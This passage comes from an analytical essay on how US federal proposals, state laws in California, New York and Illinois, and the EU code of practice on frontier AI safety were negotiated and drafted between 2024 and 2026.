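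Many state officials objected, including 17 Republican governors and 260 state legislators from both parties. The most influential objection came from Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee. Her state had passed a law to protect musicians from AI imitations of their voices. She first agreed with Cruz on a five-year version with exceptions, then withdrew because she thought it still left children and artists exposed. She argued that Congress should pass its own protections before blocking the states' protections. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to adopt her amendment removing the moratorium.

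Opposition to preemption was weaker than the vote margin suggests. Cruz voted to remove the moratorium once he was certain to lose, but he continued to support preemption afterwards. Blackburn's amendment removed the moratorium entirely, but she said she objected to overriding state laws with nothing in their place, so she might still have supported a bill that offered federal protections in exchange.

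Some Republicans wanted strict federal rules. In September 2025, Josh Hawley of Missouri introduced a bill that would make developers submit their most powerful systems to a testing programme at the Department of Energy. Developers that did not comply would pay at least $1 million a day, according to LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025).

In December 2025, President Trump tried to do by executive order part of what Congress had refused to do. An order can't repeal a state law, so he used federal funding to put pressure on states, as Cruz had. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), he told the Commerce Department to withhold part of the funding in a $42.5 billion broadband programme from states whose AI laws it considered onerous. Technology companies welcomed the order, while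 Democrats and some of Trump's own supporters opposed it. Colorado's attorney general threatened to sue, and attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia also objected. By June 2026, the effort had stalled in the courts.

Two months after the order, the White House wrote to the leader of Utah's Senate to oppose HB 286, the safety bill by Republican legislator Doug Fiefia. The bill would have imposed some of the lightest duties under discussion anywhere, so the burden on developers is unlikely to have been the only objection. The administration did not want states to write such rules, and at that point it had not asked Congress to write them either.

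In March 2026, the White House published a legislative framework that divided authority more clearly. It asked Congress to stop states from regulating how companies develop AI, but to let them keep general laws, such as those on fraud and child protection. It also advised against creating a new AI regulator. Trump was now asking for preemption while offering very little in return, which was roughly the position that had failed in 2025.

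### The draft of June 2026

The administration's attitude changed after Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes a "remarkable shift" among officials who had spent months dismissing national security risks from AI. On June 2, Trump issued another executive order, which asked developers to give the government early access to their models.

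Two days later, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Obernolte accepted compulsory duties that his party's White House had not requested, and Trahan agreed to temporarily limit state laws that many Democrats wanted to keep.

The duties would apply mainly to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers would have to publish and follow a safety plan and hire auditors licensed by the Commerce Department, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. They would have 15 days to report a serious safety incident, or 24 hours if someone was in imminent danger. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day. Employees who suffered retaliation for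 reporting a violation could get their jobs back, with double their lost pay.

In return, Congress would override state laws that specifically targeted the development of AI models. This preemption would end after three years unless Congress renewed it. States could still regulate how people use AI and enforce their general laws, and people could still sue for damages. For example, a state could forbid insurers from using a biased AI system to reject customers, but could not require the company that built the model to test it for knowledge of biological weapons.

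Broadband Breakfast pointed out that critics consider development the stage that matters most for safety. The draft could also have displaced all three state laws on frontier developers, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). These laws, in California, New York and Illinois, seem to have been the model for the federal duties. Congress would thus have adopted much of what the states had written while taking away their power to change it.

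The sponsors gave different reasons for supporting the same text. FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reports that Trahan said threats to national security, safety and jobs were growing daily. Obernolte wanted a framework that would promote innovation and protect people. Erin Houchin, a Republican from Indiana, argued that a patchwork of state laws would make it harder for American companies to compete.

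### Who objected to the June draft

Preemption of state laws drew most of the criticism. The head of the AFL-CIO, the largest US union federation, told MeriTalk that she would welcome serious regulation but would reject any attempt "to tie the hands of states" (*House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*). Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI safeguards, argued that state legislators had protected people from technology companies for two decades while Congress did nothing.

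Bullock accepted the draft's duties but rejected the rest. He called it the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but thought its preemption was so broad that the bill would do more harm than good as written. To support the bill, someone with this view would need a narrower preemption clause rather than more evidence about AI risk.

One safety group complained to Roll Call that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that the supporters included two trade associations, the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council. Their members would have gained a single national rule on development, and many of them would never have had to follow the duties for frontier developers.

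Democrats were also divided. Two joined Trahan as early supporters of the draft, but the leaders of a House Democratic commission on AI, including Ted Lieu of California, said it "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue". Lieu was still willing to work with Republicans on compulsory rules. In July, he and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a bill that would require developers of advanced AI to be able to shut their systems down.

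### What changed in the FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan split their draft into 11 bills because it covered so many subjects that up to eight House committees would have had to consider it. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the bills on research and education cleared the Science Committee in July, while the safety rules went to the Energy and Commerce Committee as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. Splitting the package let the easier parts advance, but legislators who wanted those parts no longer had to accept the safety rules to get them.

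The new bill was stricter in several ways. The text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), has three levels of duties for developers that pass the computing threshold:

- Every frontier developer must publish a report on each new model and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.
- A large frontier developer must also register, publish and follow a safety plan, and hire an outside auditor every year to check that it did so. "Large" means revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in spending on AI development over three years.
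- A very large frontier developer must in addition hire a government-licensed organisation to judge whether its precautions are good enough. The limits here are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending.

The lower revenue limit would cover a company that spends billions of its investors' money before it sells much. However, the Commerce Department could raise the computing threshold but not lower it, so if better methods produced dangerous models with less computation, Congress would have to pass another law to cover them.

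Companies would still choose and pay their own auditors, which was Fiefia's worry at the Washington panel in December. To limit this problem, the bill would bar either side from having a financial interest in the other and bar developers from making payment depend on the audit's result. The licensed organisations would have to prove their independence from the industry and could lose their licence if their work was poor.

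The biggest addition allowed the secretary of commerce to suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack.

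An emergency order would normally go through these steps:

1. The secretary makes a preliminary judgement and gives the developer a chance to respond and fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent.
2. A provisional order takes effect as soon as the developer receives it and lasts up to 45 days.
3. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the secretary has 30 days to hold it and decide.
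4. If the secretary then finds in writing that the danger exists, a final order lasts 90 days. Each renewal needs a new finding.
5. The developer can challenge the final order in a federal court in Washington, D.C.

Courts generally could not review a provisional order before the final one, so a developer might lose several weeks of sales to an order that a court later found unjustified. If the secretary was right, the pause in sales might benefit the public.

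The official summary of the June draft lists no emergency power of this kind, and the draft's deadline for most incident reports was 15 days, not 72 hours. The FRONTIER Act's text is dated July 22, six days after Hugging Face disclosed that AI agents had attacked it. The attack may have made the new powers easier to defend, but the section on emergency orders fills more than a dozen pages, so work on it probably began earlier. The Mythos announcement and comments on the draft could have had more influence than the attack.

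### Agreement on a test that nobody has applied

The FRONTIER Act would require licensed organisations to decide whether a developer had reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. It defines the risk as acceptable if the developer has taken enough precautions that the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both.

Optimists and pessimists about AI can both support that wording. An engineer who expects great benefits and almost no danger would approve nearly any model under it, while a researcher who puts the chance of disaster at 20 percent would approve very few. Neither has to convince the other before the vote, because the Commerce Department and the organisations it licenses would weigh the benefits against the risks afterwards. Sunstein described similarly open wording in earlier laws.

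The bill also compromised on the role of the states. As introduced, it would have barred them from adding duties on the subjects it covered, but would have let their attorneys general request incident reports and sue developers for breaking the federal rules. If the US attorney general sued over the same violation, the state's case would have had to wait. States could therefore have enforced the federal rules when the federal government did not.

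The sponsors again emphasised different benefits. Obernolte told Ripon Advance that the bill would protect Americans from catastrophic risk and give developers clear rules (*Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). His Republican co-sponsor Scott Franklin liked that it would affect only a handful of companies.

### The Senate talks of September

In the Senate, Cruz was negotiating with John Thune, the Republican majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. Cruz had cancelled a committee vote on AI before the August recess, saying he wanted to focus on child safety, but said in September that the committee might still hold one. Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* on September 10 that a bipartisan bill could be ready as early as the following week.

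The talks were already in trouble by then. On September 9, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, had posted her concerns on X. *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) described a dispute over how far the bill should go. According to Stan, the main argument was about who would run the safety tests. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to test and verify their models.

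No text was public, but aides and lobbyists described the terms to Reuters (*US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*, 2026). Developers would have a duty of care to prevent catastrophic harm. The commerce secretary could demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps and send government auditors to test their products. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. In return, states would no longer be able to enforce their laws on certain risks from AI models.

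Reuters could not find out what would count as "reasonable", and the senators had not decided how much power to give the government to block a model.

On September 14, two days after Anthropic's chief executive called for slower AI development, Thune told reporters that Congress could put guardrails around the most serious threats without harming the country's lead in AI. But Trump said the same day that the government already had the powers it needed, which Reuters took as an indication that he would not sign a new law.

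Trump also questioned why the leaders of an industry would ask for rules that could bankrupt them, and called the idea that AI would destroy the world a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Others might take such a request as a sign that those leaders are sincere.

House Speaker Mike Johnson had said the day before that Congress should not rush AI legislation. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that the House was about to leave Washington until after the midterms, and that by September 16 the chance to act before the election was almost gone.

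The talks had stalled by September 29. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, quoted Cruz as saying "we don't yet have bipartisan agreement on that bill". He was frustrated that any committee vote would have to wait for the session between the election and the new Congress. Klobuchar confirmed that the committee would not act before the election.

Cruz's explanation is plausible, since the senators had real disagreements about testing and about how far to go. But both parties also had tactical reasons to hold out. Trump's statement gave Republicans less reason to make concessions for a bill he might veto, and Democrats could hope for a better bargaining position after the election. Neither party cited these reasons, and negotiators seldom would, so the public record can't show how much they mattered.

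### The White House accord

On the day news of the standstill appeared, Trump signed a voluntary accord at the White House with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press reported that the accord covered internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court, according to NDTV Profit.

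The accord did not cause the Senate talks to fail. The talks had already stalled when Everett and Gold published their report early that morning. Senators may have known, however, that an agreement with the companies was coming.

Trump seems to have meant the accord to replace legislation, since he had said two weeks earlier that existing powers were adequate. It might still make a law easier to pass. If the companies do hire outside auditors, a legal duty to do so will cost them less, and legislators will be able to see whether the audits are any good. But the companies could also use the accord to argue that a law is unnecessary. A company that breaks its promise risks only bad publicity, while under the FRONTIER Act it could owe $1 million for each day it ignored its safety plan.

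Legislators still treated the matter as open. Cruz said he hoped both parties would find common ground on catastrophic risk in the next Congress, according to a November Associated Press report carried by WFTV. The office of Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, promised comprehensive legislation.

### Trahan's move from a ceiling to a floor

The November elections gave Democrats majorities in both chambers from January 2027. According to Lau and colleagues, Politico reported later that month that Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act and might go ahead without Obernolte. Her new version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one, making the federal law a minimum standard instead of a maximum. It would also widen the duty to report incidents and add audits and disclosure when developers use AI systems to build new ones with little human involvement. Obernolte had not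 agreed to the changes.

Trahan's bargaining position had changed. In June, she needed Republicans to bring a bill to the House floor, and she accepted preemption partly to get their support. From January, Democrats will control which bills reach the floor. The serious incidents of the summer may also have persuaded her that stricter duties were necessary, but they had little to do with whether states should be free to add their own. Her move to a federal minimum that states could exceed therefore looks more like a response to the election than to evidence, though many Democrats and campaigners had given her arguments for it since June.

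Democrats would still have to make concessions because they can't pass a law without Republican votes. Republicans who supported the bill mainly because it set a single national rule would have less reason to vote for a federal minimum that states could exceed.

But some Republicans prefer a floor. On November 19, Celeste Maloy, a Republican from Utah, joined the Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer in publishing an outline of the SAFE AI Act. The act would require safety plans and incident reports, establish civil penalties, and create an emergency power to stop dangerous models. In the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Jacobs argued that companies should not write their own rules while their models break into other companies' systems. Maloy stressed that the bill would leave room "for Utah and other states"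 to set their own safeguards. Her reason, which is close to Fiefia's, appeals to a traditional Republican belief in the power of the states.

The outline is not yet a bill, and Beyer said the people writing it were still asking experts and the relevant committees for advice. The support of one Republican sponsor, whose state had already tried to pass its own safety law, is also weak evidence of how the rest of her party views the outline.

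### Similar duties, different authorities

The table compares the main proposals with the accord. The House proposals since June 2026 contain very similar duties but differ widely in how they treat state laws.

| | Duties | Enforcement | State laws | Supporters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium (2025) | None | Loss of broadband money in the Senate version | Blocked, at first for ten years | Most House Republicans, Cruz |
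| June 2026 draft | Safety plan, incident reports, licensed auditors, whistleblower protection | Fines up to $1 million a day | Those on AI development blocked for three years | Obernolte, Trahan and two more members from each party; two trade associations |
| FRONTIER Act (July) | Safety plan, faster incident reports, audits, registration | Same maximum fine; emergency orders | No added duties on the same subjects | Obernolte, Trahan, Franklin and three others |
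| Senate draft (September) | Duty of care, government testing | Power to block a model, subject to the courts | Those on certain AI risks blocked | Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar, without final agreement |
| White House accord (September) | Internal controls, external auditor, board committee | None | Unaffected | Trump and six companies |
| SAFE AI Act outline (November) | Safety plan, incident reports, outside checks | Civil penalties; emergency orders | Stricter ones allowed | Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer |
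| Trahan's revision (November) | As in the FRONTIER Act, with wider reporting and more audits | No change reported | Only weaker ones blocked | Trahan, not yet Obernolte |

Sam Liccardo, a Democrat who represents part of Silicon Valley, told Saxena in September that disclosure, transparency and outside audits already had support from both large developers and safety advocates. In an Annenberg survey reported by Hendrix, majorities in both parties also said the government had done too little to regulate AI (77 percent of Democrats and 53 percent of Republicans). The question did not specify which government should do more.

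The negotiators disagree mainly about who should have authority. Obernolte wants Congress to set the rules for developing models, while Maloy and most of the Democrats involved want states to be able to add to them. The House bills rely largely on private auditors, but Klobuchar wants government experts to test the models. They also haven't settled how soon a court should be able to overrule an official who stops a release.

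Their agreement on duties does not include Trump, who rejects new legislation. Some members of Congress want to go much further, such as Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, who announced a bill in September to ban superintelligence permanently. The agreement on audits or reasonable care may also turn out to be a pseudo-consensus when officials write the detailed regulations.

### The dispute over a select committee

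Democrats also disagree about which members of Congress should write the law. Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado proposed a select committee to bring the work on AI together. He argued that Congress had made too little progress since Democrats set up a working group three years earlier. Chris Van Hollen, who was challenging Schumer for the leadership, supported a joint House-Senate committee.

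Those who would lead the existing committees were less enthusiastic. Ron Wyden, who will chair the Finance Committee, told the Associated Press he wanted to see the details, and Sanders, who is likely to chair another committee, did not endorse the idea. Cruz said taking AI away from his committee and others "makes no sense". In the House, some incoming committee leaders lobbied against a select panel to protect their jurisdictions, according to Lau and colleagues. Hakeem Jeffries, the likely speaker, had declined in October to rule one out.

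They clearly want to keep control, but they also reasonably argue that the existing committees have staff who know the subject and bills already under way. A select committee could save a broad bill from passing through eight committees, or it could become a ninth whose consent the bill needs. Senate Democrats re-elected Schumer on December 1, and he had not said which arrangement he preferred.

More than two dozen House members formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, led by Beyer, Moran and the California Democrat George Whitesides. They plan to help write bills and to investigate AI failures quickly, so that Congress has its own account of what happened. This smaller change met less resistance, perhaps because a caucus has no power over legislation and so gave committee leaders little reason to oppose it.

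State politics could also change the bargaining. Democrats won full control of six more state governments in November, and any safety laws those states pass will give both sides more to gain or lose from federal preemption.

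## How California, New York, Illinois and the European Union reached agreed texts

While Congress failed to pass a frontier AI law, three states and the European Union adopted their own rules. California's governor signed the first of the state laws in September 2025, exactly a year after he had vetoed a stricter bill by the same author, Senator Scott Wiener. Most of the drafts and committee papers from that year are public, and they show which duties were dropped and sometimes why.

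### SB 1047 and the veto

Wiener's first bill, SB 1047, covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have needed a written safety protocol, protection against hackers and a way to shut the model down. Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause "critical harm", such as mass casualties. The bill would have barred release if the risk of such harm was unreasonable, and required an independent audit every year from 2026.

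The bill changed several times before the final vote, and not always in the industry's favour. An earlier version, for example, would have delayed audits until 2028 (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047*). Wiener's main argument stayed the same. He told TechCrunch that people usually wait for a technology to do harm before they act, and that this time he wanted to "get out ahead of it" (Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*).

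Newsom (2024), California's governor, agreed with Wiener in his veto message that the state could not wait for a catastrophe. He also accepted that California might have to act alone if Congress did nothing. But he had three objections to the bill:

- It covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might prove just as dangerous, so it could give people a false sense of security.
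- It ignored how people would use a model, and so applied strict standards to harmless uses as well as risky ones.
- It was not based on an empirical analysis of where AI was heading.

The state's business lobby said the bill would have stifled innovation and endangered California's position as the centre of the AI industry (CalChamber, 2024).

### The expert working group

On the day he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom announced that he had recruited experts to help the state (Los Angeles Times, *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*, 2024). Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who heads the Carnegie Endowment, led the group. Li had publicly criticised the bill. The group published a draft in March 2025 and received more than 60 comments, with at least a quarter each from universities, industry and civil society.

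The final version of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), published in June, took no position on any bill. It recommended that developers publish more about their safety practices, that the state protect whistleblowers and collect incident reports, and that outsiders assess the models. It described this approach as "trust but verify".

In response to the comments, the group criticised thresholds based only on computing power more strongly than it had in the draft. It also put more emphasis on starting with a narrow definition of reportable incidents, so that officials would not be overwhelmed by reports, and acknowledged that compulsory disclosure might conflict with the constitutional right to free speech. On many other points the group kept its own view. Commenters disagreed about computing thresholds, which some thought necessary and others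 wanted to reject more firmly, though all acknowledged that such thresholds have serious flaws.

Two of the group's arguments were important for what followed. The first was that disclosure would cost companies little, because they already produce much of the information for their own use. The second was that third-party assessment is "essential", because developers alone can't fully understand the risks of their models. Bommasani and colleagues valued assessors with no commercial ties to the developer, so they did not mainly mean auditors it hires. They wanted legal protection for independent researchers, who risk a ban or a lawsuit if their testing breaks the company's terms of service.

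### How SB 53 grew and shrank

When the Senate passed Wiener's second bill, SB 53, by 37 votes to 0 in May 2025, the bill mainly protected whistleblowers and included plans for a public computing cluster for researchers. Wiener added the duties on safety plans and incident reports in July, after the working group had finished its work.

A committee of the Assembly, the legislature's other chamber, then made the bill stricter. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), Wiener agreed to require annual audits, but only from 2030, to give enough AI auditors time to set up in business. He also agreed to exempt developers with annual revenue below $100 million.

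By September 5, Wiener had removed the audits and raised the revenue limit for the main duties to $500 million. The attorney general also lost a planned power to update the definition of a large developer. Under the signed law, the state's technology department can only recommend such changes to the legislature. The Senate approved the final text by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). Support had been unanimous in May, before the bill included real duties for developers. The idea of pseudo-consensus would predict this loss of unanimity.

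The table compares SB 1047 with two versions of SB 53. The last column follows the signed text in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025).

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 after the July committee | SB 53 as signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10^26 operations and $100 million in training cost | Developers above 10^26 operations and $100 million in revenue | Developers above 10^26 operations; most duties only above $500 million in revenue |
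| Testing | Assess each model for critical harm before release | Publish test procedures, danger thresholds and results | Publish and follow a safety plan; summarise assessments |
| Release | Barred if the risk is unreasonable | Allowed, with published reasons if the risk is catastrophic | Allowed |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | Every year from 2030 | None |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to do it | Developer must say whether it can | No duty |
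| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if a threat is imminent | The same |
| Oversight | New Board of Frontier Models | Attorney general | Emergency services office receives reports; attorney general sues |
| Highest penalty | 10% of the model's computing cost, 30% for repeat offences | Not yet specified in the printed bill | $1 million per violation |

Suppose a developer spent $500 million on computing power to train a model. Under SB 1047, a first offence could have cost it up to $50 million and a later one up to $150 million. Under SB 53, each violation costs at most $1 million. But SB 1047's penalties were for violations that did harm or created an imminent threat, while SB 53's can apply to a developer that fails to publish its plan.

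SB 1047 would also have let the attorney general sue for damages. SB 53 provides only for the civil penalty, and only against large developers, so a smaller developer that fails to report an incident breaks the law but does not face that penalty. Legislators wrote in the introductory findings that safety will depend partly on developers taking "due care", but no section of the law requires it.

Some late changes made SB 53 broader. The July version defined a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 100 people, and the signed law lowered the threshold to 50. Large developers must also send the state confidential summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risks from models they use only internally. The July version would have made them publish these assessments.

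### Who would do the audits

Two other Californian bills dealt with outside checks on AI developers. SB 813, which Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, would have let the state authorise private bodies to certify AI models. Like Ball's private governance scheme, an early version of the bill offered developers of certified models a defence against some lawsuits, to the disadvantage of people harmed by those models.

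Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the committee that added audits to SB 53, proposed AB 1405, which would require AI auditors to enrol with the state and follow rules on matters such as independence. Such a register would help address the worry that companies will choose lenient auditors. It would not by itself require any developer to hire an auditor, so it could not replace the audit requirement that was removed from SB 53.

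### What New York changed and what Illinois brought back

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version required large developers to have a safety protocol and report incidents within 72 hours, and barred them from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Fines could reach $10 million, or $30 million for repeat offences.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December on the understanding that legislators would amend it afterwards. This is common in New York, and it gives a governor influence over the details of a bill. In California, Newsom could only sign or veto SB 1047, and his veto delayed legislation by a year. The agreed amendments brought RAISE close to SB 53. They limited it to developers with revenue above $500 million, removed the ban on risky releases and cut the fines to $1 million and $3 million.

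Even so, New York kept the 72-hour deadline, which California had relaxed to 15 days, and created an office within its Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. California had dropped its own specialised body along with SB 1047.

In July 2025, California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called audits arguably the most significant difference between RAISE and SB 53. However, its staff cited an earlier amendment of the New York bill, so New York's legislators may already have removed audits before they voted. The signed New York law does not require them. Illinois then made annual independent audits law through SB 315 in 2026, within about a year of California dropping the requirement.

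Audits may have been easier to adopt in Illinois because California had legislated first. An auditor needs something to check a company against, and by 2026 large developers already had to publish safety plans. The audit would also have been one of the few substantial new costs for a company that complied with the laws in California and New York.

Neither California nor New York restored the ban on unreasonably risky releases or the duty to be able to shut a model down. Members of Congress proposed similar powers and duties in 2026, but Congress had not passed them by the end of the year.

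### The EU code of practice

The European Union, by contrast, already had a binding law. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models, by default those trained with more than 10^25 operations, to assess and reduce "systemic risks". It leaves the details to a voluntary code of practice. Companies that sign the code have a simpler way to show that they comply with the Act, but the rest must still show it by other means.

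Nearly 1,000 people and organisations joined the process in September 2024. They worked in four groups on transparency and copyright, risk assessment, technical safeguards, and company governance. Independent experts chaired the groups and wrote the text. Yoshua Bengio, who also leads the International AI Safety Report, chaired the group on technical safeguards. Drafts appeared in November, December and March, and participants commented on each. The chairs missed the May 2025 deadline and finished in July.

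The chairs changed the safety chapter in three main ways:

- **Which risks count.** The first draft listed large-scale discrimination beside risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control. In the third draft, companies always had to examine only four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. The final code keeps those four, but companies must also consider whether a model creates other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights.
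- **How much companies must document.** The second draft attached performance indicators to many of the commitments. The third dropped most of that detail and had 16 safety commitments, and the final code has 10.
- **When outsiders must test a model.** The final code requires independent evaluators, but makes exceptions for a model that is similar to one already shown to be safe and for a developer that has searched properly and found nobody qualified.

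More than two dozen companies signed the code at the start, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter and objected to the rest, especially the rules on copyright. Meta refused to sign any of it. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act.

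Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor lobbying, complained in April 2025 that participants had unequal access to the chairs. Model developers had their own workshops with the chairs, while most other participants had to compete for attention in very large online meetings. The European Commission had announced these workshops in advance, saying that the code was addressed mainly to developers. That is a reasonable argument for consulting developers closely, since a code that nobody signed would be useless. But the workshops also gave companies the best opportunity to explain which commitments they would not accept.

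Some of the European Parliament members who had negotiated the AI Act also objected to the third draft. They said it made protection of fundamental rights and democracy voluntary, although the Act did not. The final code partly addresses their objection by including a wider duty to consider risks to those rights and to democracy.

### Five drafting techniques

**Raising thresholds.** Each increase in SB 53's revenue threshold left fewer companies with a reason to fight the bill, and New York adopted the same figure. But the legislators postponed deciding what to do about small companies with dangerous models. Bommasani and colleagues had warned that such companies exist, citing the Chinese developer DeepSeek as an example. California's legislators acknowledged the problem in the law's findings, writing that smaller companies may need "additional legislation" in the future.

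**Replacing prescribed tests with published plans.** A law that prescribed safety tests would have needed agreement on which tests show that a model is safe, and there was none. SB 53 instead requires each large developer to write, publish and follow its own plan. The leading companies had already promised to do this, so it was easy for them to accept. How safe a model has to be remains unsettled. A company can also lower its legal risk by promising less in its plan, since that leaves fewer promises it could break. The law limits this a little by naming ten subjects that the plan must cover and by requiring the company to publish a reason for each important change.

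SB 53 originally delayed audits until 2030, which was meant to answer the objection that there were too few auditors. The delay wasn't enough, and Wiener removed the audit requirement within two months. The EU dealt with the same shortage by exempting developers who can't find an evaluator, and its requirement survived. This kind of exemption ends without a new vote once there are enough evaluators, although developers might be tempted not to search very hard.

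Open terms such as "material" and "reasonable", like the FRONTIER Act's test of acceptable risk, made it easier to agree on a text and left the dispute to prosecutors and judges. SB 1047 also contained open terms, including "unreasonable risk", but did not become law. Companies may tolerate a vague duty when the penalty is $1 million but not when it could be a tenth of a model's computing cost.

**Giving the hard question to experts.** The working group let Newsom return to the subject without admitting that his veto had been wrong, and it let Wiener cite experts whom the governor himself had chosen. In the EU, the chairs could settle on a text that 1,000 participants would never have agreed on line by line. But neither group could make the political choice. The Californian experts endorsed no bill, so legislators still had to decide which of the experts' principles to put into law.

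### Better arguments or cheaper duties

Arguments seem to have improved the Californian text only partly, since SB 53 answers just one of Newsom's three objections to SB 1047 fairly well, by drawing on the working group's review of the evidence. He had first objected that SB 1047 left out smaller models, yet SB 53 applies its main duties to fewer developers. He had also objected that the bill didn't take account of how people would use a model, and SB 53 mostly doesn't either. Newsom signed it anyway, and presented it as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, so his first two objections were probably not decisive.

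The legislators' use of the working group's advice supports the same conclusion. They adopted published safety information, incident reports and whistleblower protection, all of which are fairly cheap. They did not adopt compulsory outside assessment, or legal protection for independent researchers, which would cost companies little money but reduce their control over what the public learns.

They also used the advice selectively. The group had criticised computing thresholds and cautioned against ordinary measures of company size. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted the criticism of computing thresholds as its reason for adding a revenue limit, which is a measure of company size.

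Arguments still had some effect. The July committee added the 24-hour deadline for urgent incidents after comparing SB 53 with New York's bill, and asked whether the attorney general was the right person to respond to an emergency. Under the final version, incident reports go to the state's emergency services office instead. The lower casualty threshold also made the law slightly stricter. None of these changes would burden developers much.

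The removal of audits is the best case for telling the two explanations apart, because there was a serious argument against requiring them. Commenters on the working group's draft had said that there were too few qualified evaluators and no agreed standards. Wiener had already addressed this by delaying the audit requirement until 2030. If the shortage of auditors had been the only obstacle, he could have kept that date or chosen a later one. Someone with influence therefore probably objected to the audits themselves, although the public documents don't record who asked him to remove them.

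The effects of cost and of the experts' arguments are also hard to separate, because the experts argued about cost. Bommasani and colleagues supported disclosure by writing that companies already had most of the information, and in doing so told legislators which duties companies would resist least. The bill's sponsors made the same point in the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025), calling the requirements "minimal" compared with what companies did voluntarily.

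The European code kept its provision for outside evaluation, perhaps because companies had less to gain by holding out in the EU than in California. Defeating SB 53 would have left developers in California with no frontier safety law, while a developer that rejected the code would still have to obey the AI Act and would know less about what the Commission expected. This is consistent with models of veto players.

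### Too heavy or too weak

The trade association Chamber of Progress argued that SB 53 would burden developers with planning for speculative dangers, that its definition of catastrophic risk was vague, and that published reports could help competitors and criminals. Its letter, which the Office of Senate Floor Analyses reprinted in September, also criticized a $100 million computing-cost threshold that the bill no longer contained. The sponsors replied that SB 53 prescribed no technical standards and left smaller companies alone. The claim about smaller companies is nearly true of the signed law, which requires smaller frontier developers to provide only a basic report on each model and incident reports.

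The complaint about vagueness is harder to dismiss because the drafters deliberately left terms open. In September, however, they narrowed the definition to exclude information that anyone could find elsewhere and harm to which the model did not materially contribute.

Other critics think that disclosure achieves too little. Some scholars use the term "transparency washing" for rules that make companies publish documents without changing what they do. Bommasani and colleagues accepted that disclosure does not guarantee accountability, but replied that it makes accountability more likely when journalists, researchers and officials can act on what they learn. They added that governments should plan in advance how they will use the information. SB 53 includes little such planning. It requires yearly summaries of incidents and lets officials forward reports to other agencies, but gives nobody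 the power to stop a release.

In Europe, the heads of more than 40 companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked in July 2025 for a two-year delay of major parts of the AI Act. The Commission refused to postpone the duties on general-purpose models, which took effect that August. Mistral signed the code a few weeks after asking for the delay, perhaps because it preferred clear instructions to unclear ones even if it thought the rules too burdensome.

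### Enforcement at the end of 2026

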